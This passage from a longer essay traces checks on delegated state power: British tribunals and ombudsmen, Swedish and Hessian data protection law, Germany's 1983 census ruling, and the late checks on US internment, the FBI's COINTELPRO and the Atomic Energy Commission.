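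Britain is the case that fits Lindseth's argument least well. Parliament stayed supreme, and judges could not strike down a delegation of power, however broad. Ministers kept many of their wartime powers into the 1950s, and a 1946 act only tidied up Parliament's procedure for approving or annulling their regulations. Britain nevertheless remained free, so constitutional limits on delegation are evidently not essential in a country with stable parties and no recent dictatorship.

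The dates in France cause trouble as well.

| What people could do | West Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge an official's order in court | From 1949, as a constitutional right | Since the nineteenth century |
| Refer a statute to the constitutional body, as opposition members of parliament | From 1951 | From 1974 |
| Challenge a statute there, as an individual | From 1951 | From 2010 |

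West Germany had a working check on delegation two years after it adopted its constitution. France, though a democracy throughout, took thirteen years after adopting its own to get a ruling that protected a right against parliament. During those years the check that operated in France was the Conseil d'État, which Napoleon had founded in 1799 and which was therefore not a response to the events of 1940.

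France's legal checks could not always restrain de Gaulle. In the autumn of 1962 he bypassed parliament and called a referendum on having voters elect the president directly. The Conseil d'État advised that bypassing parliament in this way was unconstitutional, and most legal scholars agreed. The National Assembly voted his government out, so he dissolved the Assembly. The referendum passed with 62 per cent of the vote, and his supporters won the parliamentary election that followed. The president of the Senate asked the Conseil constitutionnel to annul the referendum result, but it replied that it had no power to review a decision of the people.

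So the legal limits gave way when a popular president most wanted them to, but he could still lose a vote. In April 1969 de Gaulle held another referendum, on reform of the Senate and the regions, and promised to resign if it failed. It failed with about 47 per cent in favour, and he left office the next day.

Lindseth's thesis is most convincing in a weaker form. Rules like Article 80 probably matter less for stopping a determined leader than for keeping ordinary governments from setting the precedents he would need. By 1933 Germany had almost twenty years of such precedents. Lindseth (2013), in *Equilibrium, Demoi-cracy, and Delegation*, has since applied the same reasoning to the European Union, where he doubts that national parliaments can safely give powers to tax, spend and borrow to institutions with no comparable democratic standing of their own.

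## Tribunals, ombudsmen and data protection authorities in European welfare states

The right to go to court, which West Germany wrote into its constitution, mostly helps people with a lot to lose. A pensioner who thinks her allowance is two pounds a week too low probably won't hire a lawyer, and the courts could not handle all the cases if everyone like her did. Welfare states make millions of decisions of this size, so several European countries set up cheaper ways to challenge them.

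### From *The New Despotism* to the Franks report

In Britain, the 1911 act that created unemployment insurance also created local panels to hear appeals from workers whose claims officials had refused, so there was no lag between the new power and the check on it. Each panel had an independent chairman, one member from the employers' side and one from the workers'.

Many lawyers distrusted this kind of justice. In *The New Despotism* (1929), Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice of England, accused civil servants of escaping both Parliament and the courts. Statutes increasingly let ministers make rules, and some gave ministers' orders the same effect as if Parliament had enacted them, which seemed to prevent judges from reviewing them. A government-appointed committee under Lord Donoughmore reported in 1932 that it had found no plot by officials. Its members thought that a busy Parliament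 had to delegate rule-making, but that each House should have a committee to examine the rules ministers made.

The Commons set up its committee only in 1944, 15 years after Hewart's book. The Statutory Instruments Act 1946 then standardised how ministers publish their rules and put them before Parliament, which usually has 40 days to annul one. The Act also gave a defence to people accused of breaking a rule that the government had not yet published, unless officials had taken reasonable steps to make it known.

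Tribunals multiplied in the meantime. At the time of Donoughmore's report they dealt almost entirely with unemployment insurance and pensions, according to Commercial Motor's *Tribunal on Tribunals* (1957). By the 1950s they also handled rents, national assistance and complaints about doctors. By then, according to a handbook from LAG, a British legal charity, critics had shifted from asking whether tribunals should exist to asking how well they worked.

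A dispute over farmland made how officials treated citizens a national issue. In 1938 the Air Ministry bought 725 acres at Crichel Down in Dorset for bombing practice. The land later passed to the Ministry of Agriculture, whose officials refused to sell it back to the family of a former owner and arranged to let it to a tenant they had chosen. The family obtained a public inquiry, which criticised several civil servants, and the minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned in July 1954.

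In November 1955 the British government appointed a committee on tribunals and inquiries under Sir Oliver Franks. Hansard's *Administrative Tribunals* records that Lord Silkin was a member. As planning minister in 1946, he had told a hostile crowd in Stevenage that their new town was going ahead, before the public inquiry into it had opened. The judges upheld his decision because they regarded his duty as purely administrative, so he did not have to be as impartial as a judge. The Spectator (1957) hoped the Franks report would stop that kind of argument from succeeding again.

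The report, published in July 1957, treated tribunals as part of the machinery of justice and not as an arm of the department whose decisions they reviewed. It set three standards:

- **Openness** meant public hearings and reasons for decisions.
- **Fairness** meant a clear procedure in which people knew the case against them and could put their own.
- **Impartiality** meant freedom from the influence of the department concerned.

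Ministers accepted these principles at once. The Home Secretary, R. A. Butler, told Parliament that the government had accepted 79 of the 95 recommendations at least in part and rejected four outright (Hansard, 1958).

The Tribunals and Inquiries Act 1958 followed within about a year. It gave people before most tribunals a right to reasons on request, opened more decisions to appeal on points of law, and stopped older statutes from barring court review. It also set up a Council on Tribunals to monitor the system, though the council could only advise. The Lords discussed an amendment to provide free legal aid for tribunal cases, but its supporters withdrew it, according to Commercial Motor's *Transparent Paradox*.

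None of this would have helped the family at Crichel Down, whose dispute involved neither a tribunal nor a statutory inquiry. *The Redress of Grievances* (2009) notes that the committee's terms of reference excluded such cases, and that the law professor J. A. G. Griffith thought the committee had been looking in the wrong place.

### One disability claim

Suppose a woman with severe arthritis claims Personal Independence Payment, the main British benefit for the extra costs of disability. The Department for Work and Pensions awards points for difficulty with tasks such as cooking and washing. She needs eight points for the lower rate of the daily living part, and the department gives her six.

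The claimant must first ask the department to reconsider its decision. The *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* (2026) show that 28 per cent of these reconsiderations change the award. Hers leaves it unchanged, so she appeals to the First-tier Tribunal, which charges no fee and doesn't expect her to bring a lawyer. The department concedes about a fifth of appeals before the hearing.

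If it doesn't concede hers, she explains her day to a panel that usually consists of a judge, a doctor and someone with experience of disability. The panel can award the two missing points itself, whereas an American judge who overturns an agency's decision normally sends it back to the agency. But the panel must consider her condition as it was on the date of the original decision, even if it has since worsened. The Upper Tribunal, which hears further appeals only on points of law, gave this instruction in *KE (by DE) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* when it sent a case about an autistic child's benefit back for a new hearing.

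Her chances at the hearing are good. According to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), claimants won 67 per cent of hearings about this benefit between April and June 2026, compared with 60 per cent of hearings about all benefits. The tribunal received 46,000 benefit appeals in those three months, more than a hundred times the number of cases the American price-control court received in about five years.

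The 67 per cent success rate covers only decisions that reached a tribunal, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of the department's decisions are wrong. Tribunals overturned only 3 per cent of its first decisions on this benefit between 2021 and 2025. The real error rate is probably well above that, since only about a third of people who complete a reconsideration go on to appeal, and some of the others must have had good cases.

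Delay is the more obvious failure. Benefit cases that ended in the spring of 2026 had taken 37 weeks on average, and another 129,000 cases were still waiting, though a counting problem may have inflated that figure by about 5,000. The tribunal closed 31,000 cases in the quarter, so clearing the queue at that rate would take about a year even with no new appeals. But the queue is growing by about 15,000 cases a quarter.

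The tribunal also corrects mistakes one at a time. The overall success rate at hearings was 60 per cent a year earlier too, so the department does not seem to be learning much from its defeats, although some claimants win because they can explain at a hearing what a form didn't capture. In 2013 the government abolished the body best placed to press the department about this, the successor to the Council on Tribunals.

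### What an ombudsman can do

An **ombudsman** is an independent official who investigates citizens' complaints about the administration and reports publicly. Sweden created the first in 1809, after army officers deposed King Gustav IV Adolf. Parliament wanted its own representative to monitor judges and officials and prosecute those who broke the law. Swedish ombudsmen can still prosecute, but they now rely mainly on published criticism.

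Denmark's version of the ombudsman, which began work in 1955, was easier to copy because it did not supervise the courts and relied on investigation and persuasion. New Zealand and Norway passed similar laws in 1962. Britain followed in 1967 with a Parliamentary Commissioner, who could investigate the kind of decision that the Franks committee had been unable to consider. Citizens had to send their complaints through a member of Parliament, because many members feared that the commissioner would take over their role.

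In the restaurant example, an ombudsman could read the inspector's notes, question the staff and establish that the thermometer was faulty, but he could not reopen the kitchen or order the agency to pay for the lost week. Officials must show him their files, but only ministers or Parliament can act on what he finds.

This worked in one of the British office's first big cases. The Foreign Office had refused compensation to 12 British men whom the Nazis had held at Sachsenhausen concentration camp. In 1967 the Commissioner, Sir Edmund Compton, found that officials had handled the claims badly. The Foreign Secretary, George Brown, defended the original decision but paid the men anyway.

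In March 2024 his successor's office found that the pensions department had been too slow to tell women born in the 1950s that their pension age was rising. It recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950 each and, unusually, asked Parliament to intervene because it expected the department to refuse. That December ministers accepted that the department had been at fault and apologised for the delay, but refused to pay. An ombudsman's findings have the least force when a mistake has affected millions of people, because compensating them costs so much. Compensating 12 men was cheap, but this bill could have run to billions of pounds.

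### Sweden's open files meet the computer

Sweden has an older check that members of the public operate themselves. Since 1766, with some interruptions, its Freedom of the Press Act has let anyone ask to see a public authority's documents without giving a name or reason. The authority must release them unless a secrecy law covers them, and the applicant can challenge a refusal in court. A reporter could read the food agency's inspection records before deciding whether to write about them.

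Computers made this check on government dangerous for the people in the files. *When Computers Became Dangerous* (Ilshammar, 2007) describes a case that reached parliament in 1967. A company had used the law to microfilm a housing authority's records of people looking for homes, then put them on a computer and offered them for sale. Government agencies were meanwhile computerising their own files, and Sweden's personal identity numbers made it easy to match files.

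The public argument began with the census of October 1970, although its questions differed little from those of 1965. Critics on the left objected to the sale of personal data, and liberals and conservatives objected to the state's power over individuals. The parliamentary ombudsman dealt with 23 complaints. He found that officials should have collected the answers more discreetly, and that the census law did not state clearly what people had to disclose.

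The anger may have been less widespread than the headlines suggested. In a national survey that autumn, 71 per cent thought the census had been useful, and only 13 per cent had felt uneasy about any of the questions. Statistics Sweden, the agency under attack, ran the survey, so respondents may have held back criticism. But parliament acted as if the alarm were general. Ilshammar summarises the majority's view as "Laws should come first and computers next". In the spring of 1972 the three non-socialist parties and the Communists together refused to fund a central computer register of the population until a data law existed.

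In April 1973 Sweden's parliament adopted the Data Act, the first national data protection law. Anyone who wanted to keep personal data on a computer needed permission from a new Data Inspection Board. The board could set conditions, enter premises, examine computers and, as a last resort, ban a file.

Sweden's Data Inspection Board was a stronger check on banks than on the cabinet. Under the 1989 version of the law, translated in the board's *The Data Act 1973* (1996), files set up by a decision of the government or parliament needed no permission. The board gave an opinion on the sensitive ones but could not ban them. Anyone who disagreed with one of its other decisions could appeal to the government.

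Ilshammar concludes that the act restricted access to personal data "at least on paper" while the registers kept growing. Licensing also became outdated. Palme (1998) argued that full enforcement would have made almost the whole Swedish part of the internet illegal, since so many web pages mentioned people by name. Sweden replaced the act that year but continued to pass separate laws for particular government registers, as Öman (2011) explains in *Trends in Data Protection Law*. This practice at least makes parliament debate many of the largest registers individually, but it has produced so many laws that few citizens could follow them.

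### Hesse's first commissioner

The West German state of Hesse had acted before Sweden, but its law covered only the state's own administration. In the 1960s its government wanted to use computers to plan the economy and public services, and in December 1969 the state parliament passed a law to build a shared data system for state and local government. Hesse then adopted the world's first data protection law on 7 October 1970.

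*50 Jahre Datenschutz* (2020), a statement by the data protection regulator (LfDI) in neighbouring Baden-Württemberg, connects Hesse's data protection law with the Nazi years, when officials identified and classified people before murdering them. Spiros Simitis, who wrote the law, also had reason to fear government files. He came from Greece, where governments had kept records on citizens and persecuted people for their politics, as Papakonstantinou recounts in *Some words for his unique contribution to the EU data protection acquis*. People in Hesse also feared that computers would give the executive an "informational advantage" over parliament, according to *National Data Protection Laws before 1980* (2019).

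Besides protecting privacy, the law therefore gave members of parliament and local councils a right to information from the computers, provided it did not identify anyone. It also created a data protection commissioner. Parliament elected him, and nobody could give him instructions. He had to watch whether computing was shifting power between parliament and government, and could investigate when officials failed to answer parliament's requests. Anyone who thought the use of computers had violated their rights could complain to him.

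The Hessian Data Protection Commissioner had no power to give orders. His first annual report, *Erster Tätigkeitsbericht* (1972), defends this on constitutional grounds. An official who could give orders to the administration would belong to the executive, so a minister would have to supervise him and answer for him to parliament. He would then be part of the apparatus he was supposed to watch. Legal scholars had objected that the commissioner would be ineffective without such powers. He replied that senior officials had so far taken his suggestions seriously, but this was thin evidence because he had been in office for less than ten months.

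The budget gave him one mid-level official and one typist, and he had to borrow two more officials from other departments. He asked for four professional staff and two typists, which would have cost a fraction of 1 per cent of the roughly 80 million marks a year that Hesse expected to spend on computing.

He was also impatient with people who wanted to wait for the technology to settle. Once a government has paid for its machines and reorganised its offices around them, he argued, changing them becomes so expensive that the law has to adapt to the computers. For this reason, Hesse's parliament had knowingly passed an incomplete law, expecting to revise it. It has since passed four more, according to the Hessian Data Protection Commissioner (2023).

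### The census ruling of 1983

In March 1982 West Germany's parliament ordered a census of the whole population for the following spring. Householders had to answer questions about their homes, jobs, education and journeys to work, or pay a fine. A boycott movement spread, and several citizens complained directly to the Federal Constitutional Court. In April 1983 the court suspended the census two weeks before it was due to begin.

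The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) held that people have a right to decide, in principle, who may know and use their personal data, which it called "informational self-determination". The court reasoned that people who expect the authorities to record their presence at a demonstration may stay at home, which harms democracy. It added that no personal data are insignificant any longer, because computers can combine trivial facts into a profile. The state can still demand information, but only for an overriding public interest and under a clear and proportionate law.

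The judges allowed almost all the questions but struck down most of the rules on sharing the answers. If a student told the census that she mainly lived in Freiburg while the residents' register still listed her at her parents' house, the 1982 law would have let the city use her answer to correct the register. Registration offices passed data on to other authorities, so an answer she gave for statistics could have reached offices she had never heard of. The law forbade officials to use the information against her, but the judges thought this protected her too little. They also struck down rules that let officials send answers without names to ministries and local authorities, because it was often easy to work out who had given them.

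The judges also ordered new safeguards. Officials had to tell people their rights in writing, delete names as early as possible and keep census takers away from their own neighbourhoods. Independent data protection officers, which Hesse had invented 13 years earlier, became an important part of what the constitution required.

The government held its census in 1987 under a rewritten law. The judges had argued that statistics depend on trust, because people who fear misuse give false answers or none. If they were right, their check improved the state's information, much as Acemoglu and Robinson's model would predict.

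The ruling did not permanently stop the state from linking its files. Germany's 2011 census drew mainly on existing registers instead of questioning everybody, an approach the judges had considered unworkable in 1983. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Provisions regarding the 2011 Census are constitutional* (2018) reports that the court found no breach of informational self-determination.

### Early checks with little power

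| Power | First check designed for it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| British unemployment insurance, 1911 | Appeal panels in the same act | None |
| Swedish government registers on computers, from about 1966 | Data Inspection Board, 1973 | About 7 years |
| Hesse's shared data system, December 1969 | Commissioner, June 1971 | 18 months |
| West German census, March 1982 | Court order, April 1983 | 13 months, before the census began |

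These lags are short compared with the New Deal's 13 years. The Constitutional Court was the quickest and strongest check on computing because it already existed and could stop the census. Hesse and Sweden had to create new bodies, and both accepted weak ones to have them soon.

Strengthening data protection oversight took decades, and progress was sometimes reversed. When the German federal parliament rewrote its data protection law in 1990, the Hessian Data Protection Commissioner (1991) objected that it unlawfully restricted the federal commissioner's right to inspect and interfered unconstitutionally with the states' commissioners. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gave authorities across the EU the power to issue binding orders to most public bodies only in May 2018, 47 years after Hesse's first commissioner took office.

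The new powers have had some effect. In 2021 the Swedish authority, the Data Inspection Board's successor, fined the national police 2.5 million kronor for unlawfully using Clearview AI, an American face-recognition service. Germany, though, generally exempts its own public bodies from such fines. Money and staff also remain a problem. In interviews for a 2024 report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, many staff at the national authorities said they had too few people for the work, especially because complaints took up much of their time.

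A data protection authority's orders can also fail in court. In 2023 Germany's federal commissioner told the government's press office to close its Facebook page, arguing that the office could not show that the page handled visitors' data lawfully. The press office sued, and in July 2025 the administrative court in Cologne ruled that the page could stay.

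## Cases where checks came decades late

Sweden and Germany introduced data protection within about seven years, though it was weak at first. Some checks in the United States took much longer, even while Congress and the courts were restraining other agencies. In 1942 the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, and survivors waited 46 years for an apology and a payment. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) secretly sabotaged political groups for 15 years before outsiders found out. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety for two decades before Congress split the agency up.

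### Internment

Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066 on 19 February 1942, about three weeks after the price control act. The order let the Secretary of War and his commanders exclude anyone from areas they designated. Unlike the price control act, it gave people no way to protest and had no expiry date.

Lieutenant General John DeWitt, the army's commander on the West Coast, had asked for this power. *Personal Justice Denied*, the report of the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, which Congress set up in 1980, quotes his request. He wrote that "the Japanese race is an enemy race", and that the lack of any sabotage so far was a "disturbing and confirming indication" that it was coming, so by his reasoning no evidence could have cleared anybody.

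At first the army told people of Japanese descent to leave the coast on their own. This made little sense if it really thought they were saboteurs, because the inland states had dams and power lines too. Few families could sell a farm or a shop in a few weeks, and fewer than 5,000 people moved. At the end of March the army forbade the rest to leave without permission. It then ordered them, district by district, into racetracks and fairgrounds, and later moved them to inland camps behind barbed wire. DocsTeach's *Personal Justice Denied*, a teaching page about the inquiry, says nearly 70,000 of them were American citizens.

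Congress had a chance to object, because the army needed a new law to punish people for ignoring its orders. The War Department sent Congress a bill on 9 March, and Roosevelt signed it on 21 March. According to the National Park Service's *Exclusion and Evacuation*, a chapter of the inquiry's report, nobody in Congress raised civil liberties. Senator Robert Taft criticised the loose wording but did not vote against the bill.

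A House committee led by John Tolan held hearings on the West Coast in late February. The military was censoring news from Hawaii, so the committee knew only what officials had said about Pearl Harbor. The Navy Secretary had wrongly claimed that local saboteurs helped the attack. When witnesses defended Japanese Americans, members cited the alleged sabotage in Hawaii, and the witnesses had no facts to rebut them with. Earl Warren, California's attorney general, admitted that he had no evidence of sabotage and showed the committee maps of Japanese-owned land instead.

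The committee was kinder to Italians. Its first witness was San Francisco's mayor, Angelo Rossi, and members spent much time praising the DiMaggio brothers, baseball players whose parents were not citizens. Federal law barred Japanese immigrants from citizenship, and few of their American-born children were old enough to vote.

### Korematsu and Endo

In September 1942 a federal court convicted Fred Korematsu, a welder born in California, for staying near his home in San Leandro. One military order forbade him to leave the area and another forbade him to remain. He could obey both only by reporting to an assembly centre. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). Justice Hugo Black wrote that courts must give laws aimed at one race "the most rigid scrutiny", but accepted the army's judgment that it couldn't quickly separate the loyal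 from the disloyal.

No court had heard evidence on that point. Justice Robert Jackson complained in dissent that the justices had only DeWitt's "unsworn, self-serving statement". Korematsu got a less thorough review than a railroad contesting the price of hauling wheat, which could make the Interstate Commerce Commission produce substantial evidence. Even Wiley Rutledge, who nine months earlier had objected to convicting Albert Yakus under a price rule Yakus couldn't challenge, voted with the majority.

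Justice Frank Murphy showed what such a review would have found. He went through DeWitt's published report and concluded that it rested on race and rumour. The army had taken almost eleven months to remove everybody, which was long enough to hold hearings. Britain had examined about 74,000 German and Austrian residents in six months and interned only about 2,000 of them. Jackson was more pessimistic and thought judges could never really test a military decision, because the army can't safely show them the information behind it. He argued that courts should therefore refuse to enforce such orders, but that people should not count on courts to stop them.

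The Court decided against the government the same day in *Ex parte Mitsuye Endo* (1944). Endo, a California state employee, had petitioned for release in July 1942. Officials later offered to let her go if she stayed away from the coast, but she refused so that her case could continue. The justices ruled unanimously that the civilian agency running the camps had no authority to hold a citizen whose loyalty it conceded. They avoided the constitutional question by finding that neither the order nor the statute had authorised such detention.

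The army had announced the end of the general exclusion one day earlier. Courts therefore did help end internment, nearly three years after it began. It could have ended much sooner, since by the spring of 1943 the Secretary of War and the army's chief of staff had decided that there was no military reason to exclude loyal citizens. Officials kept this view from the public, and Roosevelt would not act until after the November 1944 election.

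### Forty years to get the facts into court

Around 1981 the political scientist Peter Irons and Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher for the congressional inquiry, found papers showing that officials had suppressed and altered evidence, according to a California State University, Sacramento, history of the redress campaign. Korematsu's new petition, archived by the Japanese American history project Densho, alleged that officials had withheld FBI and Federal Communications Commission reports refuting DeWitt's claims of espionage. Government lawyers had drafted a footnote to warn the Supreme Court, but the War Department made them weaken it.

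In 1983, the government neither defended Korematsu's conviction nor admitted any specific error. It asked Judge Marilyn Hall Patel to dismiss the case without examining the record. Her written opinion, *Korematsu v. U.S.* (1984), explains why she refused and instead cleared him on the evidence. *Internment, Redress, and Denial* (2004) describes Korematsu asking the government in court to admit that it had been wrong. Neal Katyal, the government's top courtroom lawyer, did so in 2011 in *Confession of Error*, which describes the mistakes of his wartime predecessor, Charles Fahy. The ABA Journal's *Acting SG Katyal Tells of Mistakes by a Predecessor* reports that Fahy had not told the justices about an intelligence report that contradicted the army's case.

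This concealment only partly excuses the wartime Court, because Murphy had shown that the army's argument was weak without seeing the hidden reports. His colleagues could have sent the case back for a trial on the facts.

In 1971 Congress barred the detention of citizens without its authority. In 1988 it apologised for the wartime detention of Japanese Americans and gave each survivor $20,000, and about 82,000 people received the money. Four Japanese American members, Daniel Inouye, Spark Matsunaga, Robert Matsui and Norman Mineta, led the campaign for redress in Congress. Matsui and Mineta had been held in the camps as children, when their community had nobody in Congress to speak for it.

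### The FBI's secret programme

The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the report of a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church of Idaho, contrasts internees with people the FBI harassed. Internees knew what the government was doing to them, but the FBI's targets often had no idea that the government was behind their troubles, so they had nothing to take to court.

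In 1956 the FBI began a programme called COINTELPRO, short for counterintelligence program, against the American Communist Party. FBI leaders thought recent court rulings had made Communists too hard to prosecute. The committee staff's study, *COINTELPRO* (1976), covers the five groups the FBI eventually targeted: the Communists, the Socialist Workers Party, white supremacists, black nationalists and the student New Left. Headquarters approved 2,370 actions in all.

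FBI agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. They falsely labelled members of violent groups as informants, which could have got them killed. In January 1969 headquarters approved an anonymous letter telling a Chicago gang leader that the Black Panthers had "a hit out for you", in the hope that he would retaliate. The FBI also bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and posted him a recording with a note that he took as an invitation to kill himself.

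Surveillance was much more widespread than sabotage. FBI headquarters built up more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. Agents investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People for over 25 years to see whether it had Communist links, although a report in the first year found that the organization tended to avoid such links. The results were poor by the government's own measure. Of 17,528 investigations of individuals in 1974, 1.3 per cent led to a prosecution and conviction. The Church Committee accepted, however, that informants had stopped some violence, including a plan to ambush police officers.

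### How it stayed hidden

J. Edgar Hoover had run the FBI since 1924. His officials concealed some activities from the attorneys general who were supposed to supervise them, but many superiors preferred not to ask. Every president from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon received political intelligence from government agencies, which gave them little reason to find out how officials obtained it. Lyndon Johnson had the FBI check the names of his critics and of his opponent's campaign staff.

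Congress rarely asked how the FBI spent its money. Senator Philip Hart, a member of the committee, admitted that his children had told him for years what the bureau was doing, and that he had assured them it couldn't happen. Few cases reached judges, and their rulings had limited effect. In 1954 the Supreme Court condemned the police for hiding a microphone in a suspect's bedroom. Within weeks the attorney general told Hoover that he didn't think the ruling applied to national security.

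Burglars eventually exposed the programme. On the night of 8 March 1971, eight activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and posted copies of its files to newspapers and members of Congress. In one memorandum, the FBI called for more interviews with left-wing activists, to convince them that there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". Another document contained the word COINTELPRO. Hoover closed the programme in April, and a television reporter, Carl Stern, sued to find out what the word meant. Congress waited to investigate until the *New York Times* reported in December 1974 that the Central Intelligence Agency had also spied on Americans. The Senate set up Church's committee in January 1975 by 82 votes to 4.

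The committee doubted that exposure alone would prevent a repeat. Both houses created permanent intelligence committees, and Congress limited future FBI directors to a single ten-year term. Two laws enacted in October 1978 added further checks. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) required officials to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people inside the United States to gather foreign intelligence. The Inspector General Act gave each of 12 departments and agencies an **inspector general**, an official who audits and investigates the agency from inside and reports to both its head and Congress.

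The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, was not among the twelve. It got an inspector general under a 1988 law, but the office did not gain full authority to investigate FBI misconduct until 2001. Like an ombudsman, an inspector general can publish what he finds but not reverse it. He is also easier to remove than an ombudsman. In January 2025, Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September that Trump had broken the law, but did not reinstate them.

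### Is the surveillance court a real check?

Judges from ordinary federal courts take turns on the surveillance court and hear applications in secret, normally with only the government present. From 1979 to 2012 they approved more than 33,900 applications and rejected 11. The court has more influence than the rejections suggest, because officials also withdraw or rewrite weak applications. The court's presiding judge told senators that about 24 per cent of the applications in one three-month period of 2013 had changed substantially after questions from the court. Officials probably also drop some requests before they reach a judge, because they must sign a sworn application.

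Larger programmes give more reason for doubt. From October 2001 George W. Bush's administration bypassed the surveillance court for some wiretaps, which the *New York Times* revealed in 2005. In 2006 the court approved the collection of records of most Americans' phone calls, but the public learned of this only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court heard both sides and ruled that the statute had never authorised the programme. Within weeks Congress passed a law that ended it and let the surveillance court call on outside lawyers in important cases.

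The court can also judge only the facts that the FBI gives it. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in them, and the department later conceded that at least two of the four orders were invalid. The inspector general then checked 29 other applications and found hundreds of places where the files did not properly support the stated facts. The department replied that only two of the mistakes it had found in those applications were material, and that neither would have changed the outcome. That makes Page's case look unusual, but the inspector general, not the judges, found the errors.

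The court is a check on officials who want to wiretap somebody for no good reason, since they would have to give their reasons under oath. It is a weak check when officials leave out inconvenient facts or when a secret programme rests on a doubtful reading of the law, because nobody present has an interest in pointing out either problem.

### A commission that promoted what it regulated

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, seven weeks after he signed the Administrative Procedure Act. The later act gave the government a monopoly on the materials for nuclear weapons and on the plants that made them. Information about either was secret from the moment it existed unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. The Administrative Procedure Act's military exception covered the weapons programme.

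Congress made an unusual effort to stay informed about atomic energy. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each house, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee could write bills for both houses, which almost no other joint committee could do. Unlike the members of Congress who voted for internment in 1942, its members had their own expert staff with access to secrets.

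In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors under licence and told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. Two years later a group of companies applied to build an experimental reactor, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, about 30 miles from Detroit. The commission's expert advisers said they lacked the evidence to be sure it could run safely there. The commission kept their report from the public and approved construction.

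The joint committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, was furious. In 1957 Congress required the commission to publish its advisers' reports on reactors and to hold a public hearing on each one, so the committee did sometimes act on what it knew. But the same law capped the industry's liability for an accident. Labour unions sued over the Detroit reactor, and in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two for the commission, deferring to its view that full proof of safety could wait until the plant was ready to run. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

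The committee failed to restrain the commission mostly because its members shared the commission's goals. Several represented states with large nuclear laboratories or plants, and their usual complaint was that the commission was building too slowly. Secrecy made this worse because other members of Congress couldn't check what the committee told them. In 1957 the commission had published an estimate that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. When it updated the study in the mid-1960s, the results were much worse. Its chairman told the committee that the damage could be substantially greater than first estimated, but the public did not see the new figures until 1973.

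Secrecy also hurt people who went to court. In the 1950s, Utah farmers sued over thousands of sheep that died after nuclear tests in Nevada, and lost. The judge concluded in 1982 that the government had deceived him, but an appeals court reversed his ruling. Congress did not agree to compensate people who became ill after living downwind of the tests until 1990, 39 years after the Nevada tests began.

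The first court ruling to force real change on reactor licensing came in July 1971. Local groups objected to a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, which would discharge warm water into Chesapeake Bay. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required agencies to weigh environmental harm in their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission had told its licensing boards to ignore such harm unless someone raised it at a hearing. Judge J. Skelly Wright of the federal appeals court in Washington said this made "a mockery of the Act" and ordered the commission to rewrite its rules.

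The commission's new chairman, James Schlesinger, did not appeal. He told the industry that it could no longer expect the commission to fight its political battles. Long hearings then revealed that some of the commission's own scientists doubted the emergency cooling systems in reactors. In October 1974 Congress assigned regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to another agency. Congress dissolved the joint committee in 1977. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the new regulator had kept the old habit of promoting nuclear power.

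### Comparing the three on five conditions

| Condition | Internment | FBI programme | Atomic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could see what the government was doing | Yes | No, until 1971 | Reactors yes, accident estimates and test data often no |
| Those affected were organised | Weakly, with few voters | Many were, but didn't know whom to blame | Weakly, until the late 1960s |
| Courts would look at the facts | Not until 1983 | Hardly any cases reached them | Rarely before 1971 |
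| Legislators had their own information | No | No, until 1975 | Yes |
| The power had an end date | No | No | No |
| Time before a working check | Nearly 3 years, to *Endo* | About 18 years, to the Senate inquiry | 25 years, to Calvert Cliffs |

In all three cases, courts did not examine the facts for years, and the power had no end date. The evidence about courts is stronger than the evidence about end dates, because the government gave way quickly once judges ruled against it. But *Endo* came when the war was nearly won, and *Calvert Cliffs* came after the environmental movement had grown strong enough to get a new statute, so judges may have been following public opinion both times.

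The effect of the missing end date is harder to judge. The Interstate Commerce Commission had no expiry date either, and courts and Congress still restrained it. If the exclusion order had come up for renewal in 1943, the War Department might have had to admit that it no longer saw a military need for it. But Congress might have renewed the order anyway, because West Coast politicians strongly supported it.

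Openness clearly wasn't enough in 1942, when the whole country could watch the removal of Japanese Americans. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy shows that information isn't enough either, because an overseer has to want to use what it learns. That second point rests on a single case, but the Church Committee is consistent with it as a contrasting case. It had much less time and had to extract information from reluctant agencies, but it was prepared to embarrass them.

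Organisation mattered most late in each case. Japanese American members of Congress pushed redress through, activists stole the FBI's files, and local campaigners brought the Calvert Cliffs case. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's view that a mobilised society produces checks on government. But the FBI's targets included some of the best-organised groups in the country, and organisation didn't protect them while the programme was secret.

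These three cases can't show how much each of the five conditions matters, because they were chosen for having failed and five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways. All three were also justified by national security, which could explain both the judges' deference and the secrecy. War alone doesn't explain the failures, since price control in the same war met all five conditions at least in part. But price control affected nearly every voter, while internment fell on a small minority whom many of their neighbours wanted gone, so the comparison can't separate the effect of good rules from the effect of having most of the electorate subject to them.

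## Government powers over AI in 2026 and the checks on them

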